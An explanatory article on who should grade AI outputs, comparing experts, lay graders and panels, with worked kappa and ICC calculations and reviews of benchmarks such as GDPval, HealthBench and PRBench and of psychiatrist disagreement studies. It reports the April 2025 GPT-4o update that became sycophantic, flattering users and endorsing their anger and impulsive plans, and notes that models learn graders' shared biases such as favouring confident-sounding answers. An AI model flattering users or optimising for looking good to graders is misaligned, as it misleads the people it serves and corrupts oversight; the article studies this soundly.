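# Who should evaluate AI outputs: experts, lay people and deliberating panels compared

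## What is being judged, and how graders are compared

The outputs of AI systems such as ChatGPT include text, images, computer code and, increasingly, actions taken on a user's behalf. The companies that build these systems depend on graders, people who score an output or choose between two, to tell good outputs from bad. Some graders are doctors, lawyers or programmers trained in the subject of the output. Others have no such training and are either workers paid by the task or ordinary users whose reactions the companies collect. Developers have to decide whose judgement to rely on, and whether to take it from one person, a vote or a group that has discussed the output. Researchers have studied much the same choice in juries, medicine and committees for decades, but the evidence on AI outputs is newer and patchier.

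### What the grades are for

One use of grading is to train language models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Graders rank several outputs of a language model. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for example by majority. A second model, the reward model, then learns from the rankings to predict a score for any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. A limited number of human choices, and the mistakes in them, therefore shape answers that no human graded.

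Grades also produce benchmark scores. On the website LMArena, users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public leaderboard. The company tells users that their votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release, though this is a claim about its own product.

The remaining use is deciding whether to release a model, and one episode at OpenAI involved all three uses. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal, and it believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check.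 Before the launch, benchmark results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update three days later.

This case is weak evidence that experts judge AI outputs better than lay people do. The testers were experienced model designers, not specialists in flattery or mental health. The case is also public only because the launch failed, and a company has little reason to write up times when its testers' worries proved unfounded.

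### How people grade, and who they are

In a pairwise choice, the grader sees two outputs and picks the better one, as on LMArena. This is quick, and nobody has to decide what a 6 out of 10 means, but the result does not show whether either output was good. On a rating scale, the grader gives each output a number. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) rated conversations in which one person shares a trouble and another offers support. One question, answered on a five-point scale, was "To what extent did the supporter validate their partner's emotions?"

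A rubric is a written list of criteria that divides one large decision into several small ones. The grades still depend on how the grader interprets the criteria. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) presents rubrics for images of objects such as guide canes and braille notetakers. A co-author who had not worked directly with the participants applied the rubrics and misread one criterion as forbidding all embellishment.

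A grader can be an expert, with professional training in the subject of the output, or a lay person without it, and either can work alone or in a panel. An independent panel combines the separate judgements of several graders by averaging their scores or counting their votes. This is meant to cancel individual mistakes, but it does not if the graders tend to err on the same outputs. In a deliberating panel, the graders discuss an output before they give a final judgement. Studies usually compare a single expert, a pooled group of lay people and a deliberating panel. However, comparing one expert with fifty voting lay people changes both the training and the number of graders, so a researcher cannot tell from the result which of them mattered.

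### Three kinds of question

Suppose a chatbot's answer to a newly diagnosed cancer patient includes the dose of a drug. The dose is a checkable fact, so the better grader is the one who is right more often. Training helps if the check is technical, but a careful lay person with the right reference book may do just as well.

The answer also sets out the treatment options. Whether it does so well, covering everything a good oncologist would mention in the right order of importance, is a question about the quality of professional work that a grader can't look up in a reference book. The better grader here is the one who applies the profession's standards soundly and consistently across answers. This assumes that the profession has common standards, but experts sometimes disagree about the standards themselves.

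Whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle about a patient's chances of survival is a matter of preference or value. An oncologist knows what patients tend to want, which is useful evidence, but a medical degree gives nobody the right to decide for everyone else. On questions like this, one group of graders is better than another if it better represents the people the answers will affect. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, accordingly treats combining such grades as a problem of fair principles, of the kind that voting theorists study.

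Coyne approaches the same differences by asking what a grade is supposed to be. Graders may extend the judgement of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their choice counts because of whom they represent, not because it is correct. To extend the designers' judgement, a company should pick graders who think like the designers. For evidence about facts, it needs graders with knowledge, and for evidence about community opinion, a representative sample will normally do. Authority, on Coyne's account, requires a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by it.

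When OpenAI hired graders for InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, it tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to Coyne. That is sensible if the aim is to copy the researchers' judgments, but it would be self-defeating if the aim were to learn what the public thinks, because it removes people who think differently. OpenAI also told graders to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standards to apply. Coyne suspects that this sort of vagueness partly explains why graders so often disagree, and recommends that developers split an output into separate dimensions and choose graders for each. That seems right for the cancer answer, where a pharmacist could check the dose, oncologists the explanation and a cross-section of patients the tone.

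### Why the choice of grader matters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes graders' mistakes in its research agenda. The *Cognitive Science* part of the agenda calls them systematic human error and lists causes such as idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds some that psychologists know well: an irrelevant third option can shift people's preference between two others, a stray number can pull their estimates towards it (anchoring), and people stop searching once something seems good enough (satisficing).

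Random grading errors mostly cancel out over thousands of grades, but collecting more grades does not correct a systematic error, such as a shared preference for answers that sound confident. The reward model learns that preference, and the language model then learns to sound confident.

UK AISI makes two assumptions about the problem. The outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately, and the model knows more about the task than its graders. Its example is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Such lay graders may reward code that looks right. Expert graders know more, but they may still know less than the model, and they have shared biases of their own. The agenda leaves open whether it helps to weight graders by their confidence, pool several of them, or let them talk before they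 rate.

The assumption that quality is knowable fits facts and a good deal of professional work, but it fits questions of value badly. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, therefore lists "plural and contested values" as a separate bottleneck, next to biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise. The assumption can also fit professional work badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that research on making AI safe contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so errors go undetected.

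### Agreement

Agreement is how often graders give the same judgement, and accuracy is how often a judgement is correct. Researchers report agreement far more readily, because they can calculate it without knowing the right answer. The simplest measure is a percentage. Suppose that two graders each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
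| A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. But each of them passes 80% of everything, and two people who did that without reading a word would often coincide. They would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone gives 68%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

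Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common a pass is. If each grader had passed 50 answers and failed 50, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed whether individual points in reviews of scientific papers were correct. Pairs of experts agreed 84.7% of the time on points from human reviewers, with a kappa of only 0.12, and 87.6% of the time on points from AI reviewers, with a kappa of 0.47. The kappa of 0.12 implies chance agreement of about 83%, which is what results if each expert accepts about nine points in ten. When chance agreement is that high, even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so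 the low figure does not mean that the experts were guessing.

More practice together does not necessarily raise graders' kappa. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 runs of AI agents, including whether the agent had complied with a written policy. Their agreement on compliance rose from 65.0% in the first round to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both had become more likely to answer "compliant". Percentage agreement, kappa and the pass rate are best read together.

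For numerical scores researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs, rather than from differences between graders or from error. With V for variance, a measure of spread:

ICC = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + V(graders) + V(error))

If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ICC is 4/6, or 0.67. This version measures absolute agreement, so it falls when one grader is harsher than another. The consistency version leaves V(graders) out of the sum and gives 4/5, or 0.80. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to calculate both, along with an older "one-way" formula. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, some graders are systematically harsher than others. This has little effect on a ranking of models if every grader has scored every model,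 but it matters a lot for a pass mark. The ICC also falls when the outputs are all about equally good. With V(outputs) at 1 instead of 4, the same graders with the same errors would have an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.33.

Authors often translate these numbers into verbal labels, which deserve some suspicion. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* gives two customary scales for the ICC, and 0.70 is "good" on one and "moderate" on the other. Kumar and colleagues call the labels for kappa inherently arbitrary.

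### Accuracy, and who supplies the right answer

Agreement alone does not show how accurate graders are. If two graders are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so the graders agree in only 68% of cases, although each is right in 80%. If they agreed in 90% of cases, they could be more than 80% accurate, or they could be making the same mistakes.

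To measure accuracy, a researcher needs a reference judgement, an answer to treat as correct. For code, running it may provide one. For most other outputs, the reference comes from people, usually experts. In the typical arrangement that *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes, tenured scholars or journalists with decades on a beat label a set of model responses, a senior expert settles their disagreements, and the resulting labels become the standard for automated graders. *Thomson* (2026) warns that if the experts' labels are inconsistent, any grader validated against them is unreliable too.

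Scoring graders against an expert reference assumes that the experts are right, which is a further problem when the question is whether experts grade better than lay people. Every disagreement by a lay grader counts as an error, even when the lay grader is correct. If one of the two graders above is the reference, the other, who is equally good, scores 68%. A flawless grader scores 80%, because she disagrees with the reference wherever it is wrong, while someone who gives the same grades as the reference, mistakes included, scores 100%.

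*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference labels can affect a result. The study used knee X-rays rather than AI outputs, but the logic is the same. Fifty-one high-school students looked for signs of osteoarthritis in 50 images, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. Measured against the labels in a public medical database, the help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had one radiologist and two trainee radiologists regrade the images, and this panel found 23 of the 50 indeterminate. When the same student decisions were scored against the panel's labels for the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with help, and the gain was no longer significant.

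The new reference was not very reliable either. Before they conferred, the three readers had a kappa of 0.381 on whether disease was present, and Baltay and colleagues present their panel as a competing expert standard rather than a proven improvement. The students' higher score is also not very impressive, because 21 of the 27 remaining images showed disease, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 77.8%.

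Researchers can also start from a lay vote, but they tend to use an expert to check it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used the majority vote of crowdworkers as its reference and had one specialist relabel 120 items to check whether it was good enough. The specialist's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the crowdworkers. This result is reassuring if the specialist's labels were correct, but the comparison doesn't test that.

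Kumar and colleagues measured how well experts agreed with one another on each question and compared other graders against that level of agreement, rather than assuming a single true answer. Expert kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question, and it would be unfair to fault lay graders for falling short of a consistency that the experts did not reach themselves. This method accounts for expert disagreement that a single answer key would hide, but it still cannot detect an error that the experts share.

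Questions of preference have no correct answer. Coyne argues that reference labels and agreement statistics are both inappropriate when graders stand in for a population. If a representative panel splits 60 to 40 on whether a joke is offensive, the split is what the developer needed to know, and an accurate poll of a divided public would produce a low kappa.

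## How experts grade AI outputs

Professionals can grade an AI system's outputs themselves, or they can write criteria for a good output and have other people or, often, another AI model apply them. OpenAI has used both methods. For GDPval, people from 44 occupations compared AI work with human work. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, applied them.

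### Recruiting the graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that professionals built from their own work, such as preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. The professionals needed at least four years in the occupation, and on average they had 14. They also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of those who applied to write tasks. It brought in more people from the same occupations to do the grading.

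HealthBench drew on 262 physicians from 26 specialties who had practised across 60 countries. According to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the physicians helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automated grading against their own. Working for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for the law and finance questions in *PRBench*. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or six years' experience.

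Such vetting shows that people have done the work, but not that they can grade it well. A quiz can artificially raise agreement among graders by turning away people who read the instructions differently, much as OpenAI's screening did for InstructGPT.

### Writing the rubric

In PRBench, an expert writes a question like those that clients or colleagues ask. About 30% of the questions run over several turns with a chatbot. The expert then writes 10 to 30 criteria that the final answer either meets or doesn't. The expert assigns each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number of points between 10 and −10.

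Each criterion must test one thing and not repeat another, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake. Together, the criteria should cover everything in a perfect answer. Each must also contain all the information a grader needs, in terms that most readers would apply the same way. A second expert edits the draft, and software checks its form. An independent expert then marks every criterion "agree" or "disagree", and 93.9% were marked "agree".

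HealthBench works similarly. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ClinConsensus* uses 30 for every case, so even the number of criteria is a design choice.

The points assigned to each criterion matter at least as much. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and another worth −8 for a harmful suggestion. HealthBench divides the points an answer earns by the most it could earn, here 20. An answer that meets the first two criteria but also makes the harmful suggestion gets 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 points, or 40%. If the rubric's author had set the penalty at −3, the same answer would get 65%.

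Graders who apply the rubric carefully will agree on the 40%, but only because its author has already decided how bad the suggestion is. A rubric removes some disagreement by settling it in favour of whoever wrote the criteria. One sample criterion in PRBench deducts points if the answer discusses section 355 of the US tax code, which the criterion's author considers irrelevant. A tax lawyer who thinks the section is relevant must still mark the criterion as met, and her objection won't appear in the agreement figures.

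The 93.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the independent experts saw a finished list of criteria, and it is easier to accept a reasonable criterion than to notice a missing one. A harder test would be to have two experts separately write rubrics for the same question and check whether the same answers score equally well on both.

HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, gives each rubric author less influence. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had three or more physicians write each rubric and revise it through repeated adjudication. *InclusionMed* (2026) gives the number of cases as 525. Hicks and colleagues also had physicians answer the same questions in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit, and the best AI system outscored them.

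OpenAI made both that system and the benchmark, but the result is still interesting. The system's answers may have been better. However, answers earn credit for every rubric point they cover, whereas a doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, though the benchmark's scoring adjusts for length, which should partly correct for this.

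Experts do not always know their criteria at the start. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for pregnant women in India with a hospital, a health non-profit and a technology company. The medical and technical experts worked out the right criteria only as they discussed early versions of the system. One was that the assistant must not speculate about the sex of the fetus. Jha and colleagues conclude that experts should help design an evaluation as well as supply labels. Lay people can write criteria too, as the rubrics for images of guide canes and braille notetakers showed.

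### From calibration to a final score

Graders often calibrate before they start grading by practising on the same examples until they interpret the criteria in the same way. *ExecRubrics* (2026) summarises earlier research on assessment, in which vague criteria led graders to interpret a rubric inconsistently or fall back on an overall impression. In that research, rubrics often had to be supplemented with calibration or sample answers. The training and quiz in GDPval probably helped calibrate its graders. Calibration makes graders more consistent, but if the practice examples contain a mistake, all the graders learn the same mistake.

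Jha and colleagues had to calibrate an automated grader because it at first agreed with their experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked answers down for admitting uncertainty and treated advice that followed India's medical guidelines as wrong. The researchers gave it the relevant guideline passages and told it to check answers against them, which brought its grading much closer to what the experts wanted. A doctor trained in another country could easily make the same mistake about the guidelines.

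GDPval uses a subset of 220 tasks for grading. An expert receives the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranks them and writes down the reasons. The grading is blind so that experts don't mark work down because a machine produced it, or up because a favourite company did. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these signs in because they did not want to alter the style or content of the work.

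More than one expert then grades the same output. In GDPval, each model attempted each task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. In HealthBench's test of physician agreement, only two physicians graded in 94.1% of cases, which is enough to reveal a disagreement but not to settle it by majority.

Finally, the researchers pool the verdicts. GDPval's main result is the share of comparisons in which a model's work beat or tied with the human's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models that OpenAI tested in 2025, reached 47.6%. But a single preference combines different qualities. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a buyer can't tell from the 47.6% alone whether the work was right or just well presented. Graders can judge these qualities separately if the researchers decide in advance which ones count.

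### How far the experts agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the HealthBench physicians. The table lists its figures alongside those from the other evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the experts decided | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 29,511 cases | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
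| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Which piece of work is better | 220 tasks, a few excluded | 70.8%, with half credit for near misses |
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Answers to 101 tasks | Kappa 0.589 |
| Maternal-health assistant (Jha and colleagues) | A score from 1 to 3 | 59 answers | Weighted kappa 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for fit with local conditions, 0.14 for communication |

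These numbers are not directly comparable. GDPval scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and computes agreement between two graders as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their scores. A win and a tie therefore count as half agreement. Two people who picked at random among the three verdicts would reach about 56%, so 70.8% is well above chance but leaves plenty of room for dispute. When OpenAI had other experts look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings said that GPT-5's version was actually better.

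The HealthBench figure also overstates how well physicians agree. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone, and the corresponding kappa is only about 0.36. The judgements also cover only 34 general criteria, which HealthBench calls consensus criteria, so they do not measure how well physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

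Experts seem to agree more when the criterion is narrow and factual. The maternal-health study offers the most direct comparison, because the same three experts graded the same answers on different criteria. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14, not far above chance, for communication, which covers readability and tone. The experts who rated empathic conversations for Kumar and colleagues also agreed far more on some criteria than on others.

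The maternal-health sample is small, since only 18 of the 59 answers were graded by all three experts. The gaps between the experts were modest. An expert's score differed from the average of the others by 0.41 points for communication and 0.27 for correctness. On a three-point scale, graders can give similar scores and still have a very low kappa.

HealthBench gives less support to the idea. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify its criteria as factual, procedural or value-laden. Physicians disagreed only slightly more on the value-laden ones, and the statistical model that included this effect explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The AI models often classified the same criterion differently, which may have hidden a larger effect.

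Physicians split in 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out relevant context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they split in only 13.4%, perhaps because doctors who don't know the right treatment can still agree that the answer should admit the uncertainty. Developers could therefore increase agreement by giving graders a fuller account of the case, but not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

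Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas seem to overstate the noise in the physicians' judgement when they attribute the remaining 81.8% to it. Their calculation has no separate term for the answer being graded, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

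### When expert intuition is trustworthy

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting a professional's quick judgement. The signs the expert can see must be reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled experts such as firefighters, agreed on both conditions despite their opposite reputations. A nurse on a ward for newborns can learn to sense an infection early, because infections produce signs and tests soon show whether she was right. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but the signs they rely on predict very little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

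AI text only partly meets the first condition. A pharmacist's training helps them spot a wrong dose whether a person or a model wrote it, but other signs of quality are less reliable in AI text. In a human report, fluent prose and careful formatting suggest that the writer took care over the content, but a language model can produce both without getting the content right. The signs of poor AI work also change quickly. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, and OpenAI eliminated them by changing the model's instructions. A grader who had learned to look for the squares would then have needed to learn other signs.

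The feedback condition is harder to meet. A physician who approves a chatbot's advice does not find out whether a patient followed it and recovered, and a GDPval grader does not see the music tour's accounts in use. Graders can learn whether colleagues agreed with them, but this teaches them to match their colleagues, including any mistakes those colleagues share. Code and calculations are exceptions, because graders can run the code and redo the calculations.

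Experts also bring intuitions from their ordinary work to grading, and some of that work gives them good feedback. But Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An emergency doctor learns from her patients whether she has missed something serious. Judging whether an AI's answer would lead a stranger to go to hospital in time is a different task, in which she has fewer cues and doesn't find out what happened.

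Experts can still be good graders. The two conditions apply to intuition, whereas GDPval's experts had source files to check and had to give detailed reasons. True-or-false criteria are likewise meant to replace a general impression with smaller checks. The conditions favor this slower kind of grading over asking an expert to glance at two answers and pick one. But even a careful comparison usually ends in an overall preference, and the grader must rely mostly on intuition to weigh a factual slip against a clearer layout.

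### What experts cost, and whom developers select

Expert grading is slow and expensive. The first time an expert graded a GDPval task, the comparison took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. Doing the task took a human 404 minutes and cost $361, so grading took about a quarter as long as doing the work. Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000 if every comparison took as long as the first. Later comparisons on a familiar task are presumably quicker, but Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate the cost of such experienced people.

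Where experts are scarce, they grade only a small part of the material. Jha and colleagues had 781 real questions from users, and their three experts graded free-form answers to 59. An automated grader scored the rest. One reason to use automated graders is that they can agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other, as GPT-4.1 did in PRBench (kappa 0.605). This does not mean that they judge as well as experts. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models, and models often favour their own answers.

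Later users of a benchmark may grade outputs without experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval with a Google model as the grader and compared its verdicts with those of two other AI models. The verdicts agreed 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, but this is little evidence of whether an accountant would have agreed with any of the models. The experts' only remaining contribution to such a study is the reference answers and rubrics, including any errors in them.

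Fatigue is harder to measure. The HealthBench physicians made 327 yes-or-no judgements each on average, but nobody graded the same case twice, so we can't tell whether their standards drifted as they went along. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Grading text is a different task, but repeating a few cases would be an easy way to check graders' consistency in any grading job.

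Vetting also shapes the group of experts. GDPval favoured people with promotions and management experience, and lists Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the BBC among their former employers. These experts may well hold higher standards than the average accountant or journalist. They may also prefer the polished documents that large organisations produce, while a small firm could reasonably want something plainer.

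An expert with genuine credentials may still not be qualified for a particular task. PRBench's questions span 114 countries, and its 182 experts are too few to provide a local author and a separate local reviewer for each country unless many of them cover several. On HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

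Experts can also be asked questions that their training doesn't directly cover. The maternal-health experts were well placed to judge whether advice about a symptom was correct. But medical training doesn't directly teach them whether a woman with little medical knowledge would understand that advice, and they hardly agreed at all on communication. The women who use the service could probably tell the developers more about how easy the advice is to understand.

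## Whether experts share professional norms

Experts are expensive, so developers want to hire as few as possible. The case for relying on just one is that professions train their members to common standards. Psychiatrists, for example, study similar material, pass exams, follow published guidelines and can lose their licence for bad practice. On this argument, a psychiatrist who grades a chatbot's answer is applying the standards of psychiatry, and any competent colleague would give roughly the same grade.

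If psychiatrists hold different standards, however, the score depends on which one the developer hired. A company could raise its model's score just by hiring a different expert. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that even on two benchmarks of everyday questions, inconsistency in the human labels changed the measured performance of systems such as ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant margin.

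### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far experts agree about mental health. They wrote messages that a distressed user might send, on problems including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them, for a total of 360 answers.

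Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explains the limits of an AI and when the user needs a professional. A rubric described each score on each factor. Before grading, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing it, practising on other examples and discussing where they differed.

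The psychiatrists still disagreed widely. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 on boundaries to 0.295 on active listening, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Across all the factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

Jafari and colleagues also calculated how far the three scores for an answer lay from their mean. The average distance was 0.598 points when the risk was encouraging suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. They conclude that experts disagree most where safety matters most. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.137 points on a five-point scale, and disagreement was slightly higher than for suicide (0.602) when the risk was reinforcing hallucinations.

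The psychiatrists' scores differed much more on boundaries. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C scored 332 of the 360 answers as 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. If a developer had counted 3 or more as a pass, A would have passed every answer and C would have failed at least 92% of them.

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A put safety first and asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether an answer would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C emphasised culture and how much a chatbot doesn't know about its user. C therefore gave a high boundaries score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari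 and colleagues regard all three approaches as coherent and clinically defensible, and argue that the disagreement reflects them rather than measurement error.

### How much the study shows

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is about right. Each approach had only one representative, so a difference in scores could come from the person rather than the approach. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The researchers interviewed them after the grading, so the psychiatrists may have been finding reasons for scores they had given on instinct. The researchers also analysed the interviews with the statistical patterns in mind. The messages were invented and got only one reply each, whereas a psychiatrist would question a real patient before deciding anything.

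The low ICCs may partly reflect answers that were too similar in quality. C's scores on the two harm factors averaged above 4.7, and the rubric gives a 5 to an answer with no foreseeable harm. With so few dangerous answers, even small disagreements would produce a low ICC. The paper's discussion treats high scores on these factors as a sign of more harm and concludes that C saw more danger than the others did, but under the rubric C's scores mean that C saw less. C was strict about boundaries and empathy but apparently not about safety, so C's approach looks less unified than the paper suggests.

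The wording of the rubric might explain the gap of 1.7 points on boundaries, which the similarity of the answers can't. The rubric describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and straying into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as stating the AI's role clearly and recommending professional care when warranted. An answer that tells the user to see a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. A and C still had to score such answers, and when A chose 4, C nearly always chose 2.

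Two yes-or-no criteria, one for the reminder and one for the referral, might have led A and C to agree on what each answer contained. They would still have disagreed about how much the reminder was worth, which is a real difference in norms but a much narrower one than an ICC of 0.087 suggests.

The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle several graders and ordered scores. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a large, constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative even if all the graders rank the answers in the same order. The consistency version of the ICC, which ignores such differences, would help to show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only the absolute-agreement version.

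### Clinicians who agreed more

On a similar subject, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, most of whom were meant to be at some risk of suicide. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists graded each conversation on five dimensions of safety, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

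All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. In another 113 they split two to one, and the psychologist was in the minority in only seven of these. The psychologist's rating therefore nearly always matched the majority's, which is consistent with the argument for using a single expert.

However, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, so they may have shared the company's way of working as well as their profession's. They also graded with a 30-item form with concrete criteria, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The rubric already covered the point on which A and C disagreed, classing a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm.

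Some large disagreements remained, most commonly between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", a split that made up 27.5% of all disagreements between pairs of clinicians. The concrete rubric probably helped overall, but the two studies also differed in conversation length, rating scale and the graders' employer, so comparing them can't show how much.

Agreement among OpenAI's clinicians fell in between. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers involving serious mental health situations and agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not correct this for chance or publish the share of answers that clinicians found desirable. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was half, but only between 0.09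 and 0.28 if it was 80%.

Based on the same review, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. If the same clinicians graded both models, a comparison like this can be reliable even when they disagree a lot, because a strict clinician will mark down both models. One clinician's verdict on one answer is much less reliable.

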